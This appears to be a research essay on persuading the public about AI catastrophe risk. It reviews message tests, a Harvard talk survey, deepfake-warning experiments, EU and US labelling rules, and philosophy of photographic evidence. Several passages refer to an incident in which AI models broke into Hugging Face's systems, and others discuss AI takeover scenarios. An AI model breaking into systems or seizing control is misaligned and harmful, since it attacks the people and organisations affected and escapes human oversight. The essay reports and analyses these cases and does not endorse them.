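The improvement may not be due to the incident alone. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it calls the effect "sizable" without giving a score. Between the rounds, it also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The August script also admitted that the subject sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. That admission could have helped by itself, because sceptics have less to argue against when the speaker raises their objection first. Testing four scripts, with and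 without the incident and with and without the admission, would separate those two effects.

In the July round, participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants only those measures may not need to show people a frightening film, or even convince them that catastrophe is plausible. But MIRI wants a halt to superintelligence, which makes little sense to someone who thinks the danger is fantasy.

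The incident made the threat believable to some liberals in the August groups, but they still doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

### How much one incident proves

A real incident, unlike an invented clip, can be evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is twice as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who gave catastrophe a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) should then move to odds of 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. A sceptic such as LeCun would put that ratio much closer to 1, and a ratio of 1.2 would raise the estimate only to about 6%. Either way, the incident justifies a modest increase, but a horrified listener may raise their estimate much more.

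Campaigners also choose which incident to describe, and they naturally choose a bad one. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories that vividly illustrate present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", because of the availability heuristic. Critics of invented scenes object to this same bias. True stories can therefore also lead people to misjudge how common such harms are, although listeners can at least look up what happened and hear what the company and its critics say.

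Some people don't believe even a documented incident. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public divided over OpenAI's announcement of the breach. Hugging Face's conduct is hard to explain as part of a stunt, because the company gains nothing from advertising OpenAI's models and had to use a Chinese AI model on its own machines to fight off the attack. But the suspicion shows that an AI company can lose trust even when the story it tells is true.

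### Extinction comes last

The strongest evidence against extinction messages is a test Trippenbach and colleagues ran for the Seismic Foundation on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. In each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Most demographic groups ranked existential risk worst or second worst, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

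Unlike ordinary polls, this method forces people to choose. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could give both answers, so the poll can't show which concern would win if a campaign had room for only one.

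A ranking has the opposite weakness. Choosing a best message also means choosing a worst one, so one message has to finish last even if they all work. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without reading any message, 25% after reading one about jobs and 20% after reading one about extinction. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures. Trippenbach's team did not include a group that read no message, so the results can't rule this out.

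Respondents were also judging what would move them to act, and those judgments may be wrong. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore produce less action than its rank suggests.

With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also pull down a theme's score. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a first-person line about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was neutral. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how they presented it, but they list imagery as something still to test. For a film-maker, their result shows that the subject is hard to make persuasive in a sentence, but it leaves open whether ten minutes of film would do better.

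Opinion may have changed since that October, which was nine months before the Hugging Face incident. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. If people still worry more about human misuse, a film about a machine that turns on its makers depicts the kind of catastrophe viewers find hardest to believe.

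Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about present harms. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. They hope anger over such cases will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, measures that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause.

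They admit that the plan could stall. Parents who want chatbots kept away from children may be satisfied with an age limit, which would not prevent an AI takeover. Search figures are also a poor measure of political support, because people look up a shocking story whether or not they want a law.

### An hour at Harvard

A long, direct argument about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk, at least with a sympathetic audience. On March 11, 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave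 before and after the event.

Attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because attendees chose from ranges that were 20 points wide in the middle of the scale, so the median could only stay the same or jump 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

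| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers to the topic changed their views the most, as expected if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. But they may also have been the most eager to please a speaker they had just spent an hour with. Participants reported their familiarity with the topic only afterwards, when those who had just changed their minds might have understated what they knew before.

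The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed before the talk that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The matched answers cover only half of the roughly 180 people who came. The study had no control group, and Soares helped write up the effects of his own talk.

Attendees also became more confident in their answers, which Kestin and Soares treat as a sign that the attendees had updated their beliefs. But people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. Most of the Harvard audience was already far above that figure, and the average estimate moved further away from it. Whether the audience became better calibrated depends on whether Soares or the median researcher is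 right.

#### Plain arguments with a comparison group

Two informal online experiments included the comparison that the Harvard survey lacked. In the main round of AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the probability of AI catastrophe before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. About 65% kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise was 1.3 points. One of the eleven was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Readers rated it the third most compelling, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did.

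The argument from expert opinion did worst, much as the executives' warnings had failed with conservatives in the Engagious groups. A reader of the post suggests a different reason, that the expert figure may have pulled people's estimates down. The argument gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and the average respondent had started at 24%. With only about 45 respondents per argument, chance could also account for much of the arguments' ranking.

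In an early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people then lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. At Harvard, where Kestin raised objections and Soares answered them immediately, estimates went up. The two audiences had little in common, but if a film-maker adds a sceptic for balance, the effect on viewers will probably depend on who speaks last.

Scott Alexander ran the other experiment on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He used the last digit of readers' birth dates to assign them either one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay about whether we live in a simulation. Concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI essays did not differ significantly in effect.

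The participants were loyal readers, and most already knew the subject, so the result may not apply to a cinema audience. A commenter also suspected that some were being polite. Still, few tests of AI messages have both a placebo and a follow-up, and this one suggests that plain prose has a small effect that partly lasts.

### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics worry that stories about AI causing extinction distract people from what AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control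 group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets differed in subject but not in tone.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for present harm rose by 0.18 points. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people rated how serious those harms would be 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That fall was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

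Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, which fits the Seismic ranking. Together, the two studies suggest that extinction messages are a weak way to mobilise people but do little damage to other causes.

The experiments cannot settle the whole dispute about distraction, however. A person can worry about both extinction and present harms, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction stories could therefore crowd out present harms in the news and in debate without changing what any reader thinks. Hoes and Gilardi also came to doubt their question about capability, because people may have confused how likely a catastrophe is with how bad it would be. A higher score does not necessarily mean that people thought a catastrophe more probable.

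### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to have directly compared a synthetic scene of an AI catastrophe, a documented incident and a plain argument. Engagious tested an incident against famous names, and Seismic compared themes in single sentences. The Harvard audience heard only one case, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines.

The closest test is a small pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts: expert opinion, an explanation of why AI systems pursue unintended goals, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. The story scored highest on raising concern (1.88) and the explanation of goals scored lowest (1.24), but chance could explain the differences. The pilot had no control group that read no text, and it relied on people's own reports of how much the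 reading had changed their minds. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

An older test of media items about extinction shows why the comparison group matters. According to *Paper Summary*, between 26% and 64% of participants raised their estimates, depending on the item. The test grouped people who lowered their estimates with those who didn't change them. In the AI Impacts poll, a fifth of people raised their estimates and nearly as many lowered them, so a figure near 26% could mean very little.

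Randomised trials of videos about AI have begun, but on dangers other than catastrophe. In June 2026 two Cornell economists registered one with a planned 1,500 participants (Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*). Participants watch a video about technology replacing workers, one about technology making workers more productive, or one about an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include their support for regulating AI. The registry does not list any results yet.

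A researcher who wanted to fill the gap would have to separate the effect of the event being real from the effect of watching it rather than reading about it. If a film about an imagined takeover were more persuasive than a page about the Hugging Face incident, the difference could come from the film format or from the larger disaster. Separating these effects takes a film and a text about each event, plus a plain argument and an unrelated control. With about 400 people in each of these six groups, the researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two. The total of 2,400 people is fewer than Bünzli and Eppler recruited for their experiments on generated climate pictures. The texts would need to be as long as the films, because *Let's Get Reel* found that a generated video on foreign policy was more persuasive than a short text but not more persuasive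 than a long one.

The film about Hugging Face would be awkward to make because the models broke in through software, which left nothing for a camera to record. The film-maker would have to stage the break-in with actors or generate it, so the film would be a synthetic depiction even though the incident is documented.

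## The "Beat Biden" advertisement and what labels achieve

A film-maker could truthfully label an AI-generated film "made with AI" whether it depicted the Hugging Face break-in or an imagined AI takeover. In spring 2023, the Republican National Committee (RNC), which runs the US Republican Party, and the human rights group Amnesty International put nearly identical notices on pictures within a few days of each other. The RNC's pictures depicted disasters that had not happened, while Amnesty's depicted police violence that had taken place.

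### Thirty seconds of a second term

The RNC released "Beat Biden" on April 25, 2023, about an hour after President Joe Biden launched his re-election campaign. The committee said it had built the 30-second video entirely with AI imagery, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Republicans counter Biden's reelection bid announcement with dystopian, AI-aided video* (2023). The video shows China invading Taiwan, shuttered shopfronts, a mass of migrants crossing a river, and troops gathering on the outskirts of San Francisco.

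Invented news reporters describe these events as if they were happening. MediaPost's *RNC Uses 100% AI Dystopian Ad To Attack Biden* quotes one announcing that "officials closed the city of San Francisco this morning" and another reporting that 500 banks have shut. By contrast, the on-screen text consists of hypothetical questions such as "What if financial systems crumble?", according to Deseret News' *Republicans responded to Biden’s announcement with an AI-generated ad*. The words "Built entirely with AI imagery" appear in small, faint letters in the top left corner.

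A question can't be false, so the "what if" wording meant the RNC didn't have to defend a prediction. But that wording appeared only as on-screen text, so someone listening from the next room would hear only the news reports.

The advertisement also implies that these disasters were more likely under Biden than under a Republican. Suppose China had a 5% chance of invading Taiwan under one president and a 6% chance under the other. The choice of president would then change the risk by one percentage point, but the video shows an invasion happening. The video gives no reason to think that Biden would make an invasion more likely. Biden did not get a second term, so nobody can check the prediction. Many warnings about AI have the same problem. If governments stop companies from building superintelligence, nobody will find out whether it would have caused a catastrophe.

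In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *How will generative artificial intelligence affect political advertising in 2024?*, advertising professor Michelle Nelson calls the video a classic fear appeal. Viewers it frightened had an obvious remedy, voting against Biden, whereas viewers frightened by the prospect of an AI takeover have no option that simple.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought the video "walks a very fine line". He approved of presenting the scenes as hypothetical but wanted a more prominent notice. An anonymous Republican insider liked the concept but thought real footage would have been stronger.

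Few viewers can have mistaken the scenes for news, because they were set after an election that was still eighteen months away. Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Making Politics Easier, Cheaper and a Lot More Dangerous* (2023) called the scenarios "pretty obviously fictional", though the images looked real. The activist Jack Posobiec had recently posted a riskier fake video, in which Biden announced a military draft over the war in Ukraine. Posobiec described it as a "sneak preview of things to come", but a president could have announced a draft that same day, so anyone who saw the clip without the description might have believed it.

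### Amnesty's pictures of real violence

Amnesty's Norwegian branch posted its AI-generated pictures to mark two years since Colombia's National Strike, a wave of protests in which dozens of people died. One picture showed police dragging away a woman draped in the Colombian flag. Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023) pointed out that the flag's stripes were in the wrong order, the faces were warped and the officers' names were gibberish.

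Amnesty had a serious reason for not using photographs. Protesters had covered their faces for fear of reprisals, and the authorities were prosecuting some of those who hadn't. Amnesty also told Gizmodo that many of the abuses happened in the dark, after security forces cut the electricity. It labelled each picture "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", and said it left the imperfections in so that nobody would mistake the pictures for photographs.

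The main criticism was that when a respected organisation like Amnesty publishes generated pictures of abuses, governments can more easily dismiss genuine footage as fake, not that Amnesty had fooled anyone. Sam Gregory, who leads WITNESS, a human rights network that works with video, told Gizmodo that authoritarian governments already dismiss real footage this way, and activists then have to prove that it is real. A label doesn't solve that problem and may even add to it, because it confirms that human rights groups use generated pictures.

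Amnesty also had better evidence. There were thousands of photographs of the protests, and its own posts included an interview with Leidy Cadena Torres, a political scientist who lost an eye during the protests. After the criticism, Amnesty deleted the generated pictures. Its director for the Americas, Erika Guevara Rosas, said it did not want them to "distract from the core message" about the victims, according to Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*.

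Campaigners who generate scenes of documented AI incidents run the same risk. Some people already suspected that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack was a publicity stunt, and a generated film of the attack would give them another reason to dismiss the account.

A viewer who relied only on the notices would have learned that AI had made both sets of pictures, but not whether the events shown had happened.

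### How much influence a warning removes

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports their three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. The experiments used deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos that appear to show people saying or doing things they never said or did.

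In the first two experiments, participants watched what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar to taking a bribe. Some participants saw an actor playing him, and others saw the same scene after AI had replaced the actor's face with another man's. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

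Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say. The table shows the average ratings in Experiment 2.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real recording of the actor |
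|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average rating was −0.29, compared with 2.14 for people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 for those who read the specific warning. If the warned viewers had ignored the deepfake completely, their average should have been about the same as the control group's. The warning removed 1.52 of the 2.43 points between unwarned viewers and the control group, or about 63% of the video's influence. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, so the true share could be well above or below that.

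The generic warning reduced the deepfake's influence about as much, but it did not make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also made them less sure of Carter's guilt when the recording was real. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason. Their result supports Gregory's concern, since people who have only heard that fakes exist may begin to doubt genuine footage.

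Experiment 1 had a similar result, with an average of 0.87 after a specific warning and −0.40 in the control group. Even among the 52 people who accepted that the video was a deepfake, 28 judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In Experiment 3, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. People who had read the warning still leaned towards believing the fake confession (1.04).

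#### A fake inside a story

Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man on the evidence of a fictional deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" may have confused people about what counted as evidence. Some participants may have accepted Carter's confession as true within the story, as film audiences accept that a character is a murderer. The researchers found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they can't rule it out.

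Some of the remaining influence may also have a more rational explanation. A warning can be mistaken, so someone who thinks a video is *probably* fake still has some reason to suspect Carter. In Experiment 2, when people who had read the specific warning were asked whether the video was a deepfake, their average answer was 1.88, close to "probably yes".

A follow-up by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (August 2026), reported two much larger experiments, with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician. Unlike the warning in the earlier experiments, this one also said the content was "likely to be false". It lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who had only read about the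 accident.

In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting the witness did not make the warning more effective. Together, the warning and the negative introduction removed only about half of the video's influence. These results are unlikely to be due to chance because the samples were larger, but the case was again fictional, so the objection about nested fiction still applies.

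#### Arguments keep their force

A label may make no difference to how persuasive a written argument is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

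The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Labels are therefore unlikely to make messages much less persuasive, at least for calm, factual text about issues on which most people have no firm opinion. The researchers collected their data in 2024. They expect that a label might matter more for emotional or personal messages.

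The label gave readers no good reason to discount the messages, because an argument for paying athletes is equally strong whoever writes it. A confession, however, is worthless as evidence if the person never made it.

### Why a scene of the future is different

Few viewers would mistake a scene of an AI takeover for real footage, so the label "made with AI" prevents little confusion. The label is more useful on a clip that could pass for today's news, such as one showing a drone attack on a city or a president announcing a draft.

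Success is also harder to define for a label on an invented film. People who learn that Carter's confession is fake should return to the control group's rating. But a viewer who learns of a new possibility from an invented film can be right to raise their estimate a little, so a label that leaves some of the film's influence in place has not necessarily failed.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a fake can keep its influence because people who learn that the witness is not real still want to know who drove the car, and the accusation is the only answer they have. Viewers of a takeover film may be similar, because few have another detailed picture of how advanced AI could turn out. If so, showing a second outcome, as the written *AI 2027* does with its "slowdown" ending, might help more than a notice, though no experiment has tested this.

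### What a better label would add

The most important confusion is about how likely the depicted events are. A viewer may know that AI made the pictures and still take them for a forecast, or assume that experts expect something like them. The table compares four possible label wordings. The estimate in the last one is invented.

| Wording | What a viewer learns | What the viewer still doesn't know |
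|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | How the film-maker produced the pictures | Whether the event has happened, and how likely it is |
| "Imagined scene: this has not happened" | The event is invented | How likely it is |
| "One of many possible outcomes" | The film-maker does not claim to know what will happen | How likely this outcome, or any catastrophe, is |
| "The writers put the chance of events like these at 2%. Other experts disagree." | How likely the writers think it is, and that their view is disputed | Who is right |

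The second wording would have distinguished the two 2023 cases, because the RNC could have used it truthfully and Amnesty could not. It is short enough to stay on screen throughout a film, and people don't have to agree about probabilities to use it.

The last wording addresses likelihood directly but is easier to misuse. The estimate has to refer to the events shown, unlike Christiano's "coin flip", which is about takeover in general. Viewers may also shift their own estimates towards the number they see, even if it is a poor one, as some people in the AI Impacts poll may have done.

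The warning used by Spearing and colleagues is the closest tested equivalent of such a label, since it covered both how the video was made and whether to believe it. It only partly worked, which suggests that expectations should be modest. Participants also saw it alone on the screen for at least five seconds, which is far more attention than most people give to small print in a corner. A label can also reduce trust in the sender, as Bünzli and Eppler found with their pictures of climate disasters.

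Researchers could compare these wordings cheaply by showing viewers the same takeover clip with each label, and with no label, and asking how likely such events are by a given year. If viewers gave the same estimates with "made with AI" as with no label, campaigners would know that this label doesn't improve calibration.

### What the law requires in December 2026

European law requires only the first of these disclosures. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty applies from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary and sets out ways to comply.

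The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made content that resembles "existing" people, places or events, among other things, and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" to include anything that "can plausibly exist", so the duty could apply to a film about an AI takeover even though none has happened. Its examples of content outside the definition include flying sphinxes and talking mice. An empty avenue with drones overhead would probably count as a deepfake, even if the viewer thinks that superintelligence is a fantasy.

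Publishers have to consider how photorealistic a scene is, what their audience expects, and whether children or people who know little about AI might think it is real.

A lighter duty applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the use of AI, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission interprets this exception strictly. The full duty applies if viewers might be unsure what kind of work they are watching, or if the work mixes information with fiction. A takeover scene in a feature film would normally qualify for the lighter duty, but a campaign film with invented news reports and a call for legislation probably would not. The faint lettering in "Beat Biden" would be a poor model for the campaign film's label.

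Article 50 also requires companies that make AI generators to add marks that software can detect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, gave generators already on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That grace period is now over. It never covered people who publish deepfakes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Publishers can't rely on these marks in place of a label, because viewers can't see them.

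Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the Act also covers American businesses whose AI output reaches users in the EU. But the duty to label a film depends on the tool used to make it. Campaigners who remade *Slaughterbots* with an AI generator would probably have to label their version, even if it looked identical to the original, which has computer-generated drones but would need no label under Article 50.

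The US First Amendment strongly protects political advertising. Nelson points out that federal truth-in-advertising rules cover an advertisement for a cheeseburger but not one for a candidate. Within days of the release of "Beat Biden", Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill to require disclosure of AI-made content in political advertisements, but it did not pass in that Congress. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided against writing a new rule for AI. It said its existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology is used, but "Beat Biden" was openly a Republican production.

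States have gone further. By early 2024, California, Texas, Michigan, Washington and Minnesota had passed laws on political deepfakes, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. Nelson thought it unclear whether such laws were constitutional, and in October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a newer California law on free-speech grounds. These laws concern elections, so they would rarely apply to an AI takeover film that doesn't mention a candidate.

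For American campaigners, platform rules may matter more. By early 2024, Google required a prominent disclosure on AI-generated political advertisements "that alter people or events", including those on YouTube. Like Article 50, that rule concerns how the pictures were made, so an advertiser can comply without indicating how likely the events are.

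## Whether a realistic picture of an event that has not happened is honest

An advertiser can obey every disclosure rule and still leave viewers with a false belief. Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. By that definition, a campaigner who expects AI to empty a city does not lie by showing an empty avenue as a possibility, but would lie by presenting the scene as real footage. A film can also mislead without making any false statement, and most of the argument about honesty concerns such films.

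### Why people trust photographs

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in "Transparent Pictures" (1984) that anyone who looks at a photograph literally sees the thing in it, as one sees a distant ship through a telescope. Many philosophers reject that claim, but it rests on the useful observation that what a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the camera, whatever the photographer believed. In an example adapted from Walton, an explorer who hallucinates a dinosaur in the jungle will sketch a dinosaur, but his photographs will show only trees.

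Rini (2020) notes in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that Walton was not making a point about evidence. Other philosophers soon did. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin argued in 2004 that a photograph carries information about how things looked, though not about where they are in relation to the viewer, and that people value photographs as evidence because they believe that photographs as a class reliably show how things looked.

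Rini had visited Agrigento in Sicily, so Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple there looked wrong when Rini saw it in a Berlin gallery. A photograph confirmed that the view is impossible, because Klenze had rearranged the temple and the city for a better composition. A painting is a kind of testimony, and is only as reliable as the painter is skilled and honest.

A generated scene of an empty avenue is testimony too, because it shows what the film-maker believed or wanted, but it looks like a picture that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. Viewers therefore give the film-maker some of the trust they place in real photographs, which they would not give a cartoonist who drew the same avenue.

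How serious this objection is depends on what kind of picture viewers think they are seeing. If Cohen and Meskin are right that people trust a picture because they think it belongs to a reliable class, someone who takes the avenue for a film scene has no reason to trust it as a record. The objection is therefore decisive against disguised footage but much weaker against a scene that everyone knows is invented. A defender of such a scene still has to explain why it should be photorealistic. One fair answer is that realism may hold people's attention better, though Bünzli and Eppler's climate experiments gave little reason to expect a realistic picture to persuade better than a drawing.

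### Reasoning from things that never happened

People who know that a scene is invented may still reason from it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that more than half the people he tried to talk to about advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He describes *The Terminator* as "not believed, but it is available", since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. When he asked people to suppose that someone built a very smart AI, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the war had happened on some other planet.

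He blames this partly on the fact that an author has to decide what happens in a story, even when a character doesn't know. He shows how odd an undecided story would be by inventing a hero whose weapon against the Space Monsters is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

His other complaint is that people start by discussing one specific future without the evidence to single it out. Suppose the future in *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities. Each bit of evidence halves the number that remain, so it takes 98 bits to get down to four candidates and only two more to pick one. Someone who opens with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped nearly all of this narrowing. Firmly answering "probably not" doesn't correct the mistake, because the conversation is still about robot armies.

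This criticism applies most strongly to entertainment. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films don't show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning, because that would be no fun to watch. *AI 2027* avoids this distortion, but it still had to follow a single path to extinction.

Yudkowsky has since used a story himself. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, follows an invented AI called Sable. That is consistent with the 2007 essay if the story only illustrates an argument made elsewhere. One can check this by removing the story and seeing whether any reason for the conclusion remains. The book would still give reasons without Sable, whether or not its argument is right, but the twenty-second clip of the avenue would give none, because the scene is all it contains.

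If viewers treat an invented scene as a precedent, the mistake is theirs, and the film-maker has not necessarily been dishonest. But showing the scene is dishonest when the film-maker knows viewers will make this mistake and relies on it.

### A method that works for any cause

Scott Alexander's complaint is about persuasion in general. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), he responds to a journalist who suggested fighting misinformation with engaging documentaries. Alexander writes that health officials can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and tobacco companies can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the companies funded. If both hire good film-makers, both films will convince people, whatever the facts are.

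He calls such methods symmetric weapons, as are violence and rhetoric. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under ideal conditions, the side that is right can produce better evidence. A side that uses only symmetric weapons can at best "win by coincidence", when it happens to have the better speaker or cameraman.

Generated scenes fit this description better than documentaries do. A documentary-maker who wants to show a smoker's lungs can film real ones, while someone defending a false claim may have trouble finding anything to film. This gives true claims a small advantage, which disappears when any scene costs about a dollar to generate. The method may sometimes even favour the wrong side, a possibility that Davis Kingsley raises about persuasion generally, according to LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*. Generated scenes favour visually striking dangers, such as a drone swarm, over a slow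 loss of control over institutions, even if the slow loss is more likely.

A method can be symmetric, meaning it works equally well for true and false claims, without being dishonest. A microphone amplifies true and false speeches equally, and nobody objects to microphones for that reason. Symmetry shows only that a film's success is no evidence that its message is true. Alexander also concedes that people should use symmetric weapons, since their opponents will, as long as they don't mistake these weapons for a long-term solution.

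That concession is reasonable for a campaigner who would otherwise lose, but it does harm when both sides act on it. If an AI company answers each takeover film with an equally good film about abundance, public opinion may end up roughly where it began, with everyone arguing about scenes instead of reasons.

### What fakes do to real footage

Invented scenes might also harm people who never see them, by making real recordings less useful. Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, meaning that they help catch some of the errors in what people say. Sometimes a recording directly exposes a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation. More often, in Rini's view, recordings make testimony more accurate without anyone playing them, because witnesses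 who know that an event may have been recorded are more careful about what they say.

Rini worries more that people will stop believing recordings than that they will believe fakes. The philosopher Don Fallis makes a related argument that videos in general become weaker evidence as fakes multiply (summarised in Sorell, 2022, *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*). As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a drone attack has taken place, and then you see a video of it. If such a video would turn up 90% of the time after a real attack and 1% of the time without one, your estimate should rise to 91%. If fakes become common enough to raise that 1% to 30%, the same video should raise your estimate only to 25%.

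Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that fakes give to people who did something wrong. Someone caught on a genuine video can say it is fake, and the excuse becomes more credible as the public learns more about fakes. Amnesty's critics feared this, and labelling synthetic films does not prevent it. A company whose delivery robot injured someone on camera could point to the campaigners' films as proof that anyone can make such a clip.

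Some evidence suggests that the liar's dividend was small a few years ago. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) tested politicians' false claims that a real scandal was misinformation. The claims won back support when the evidence was a written report, but they mostly failed against video, and they did not lower general trust in the media. Video generators have improved so much since then that the result for video may no longer hold.

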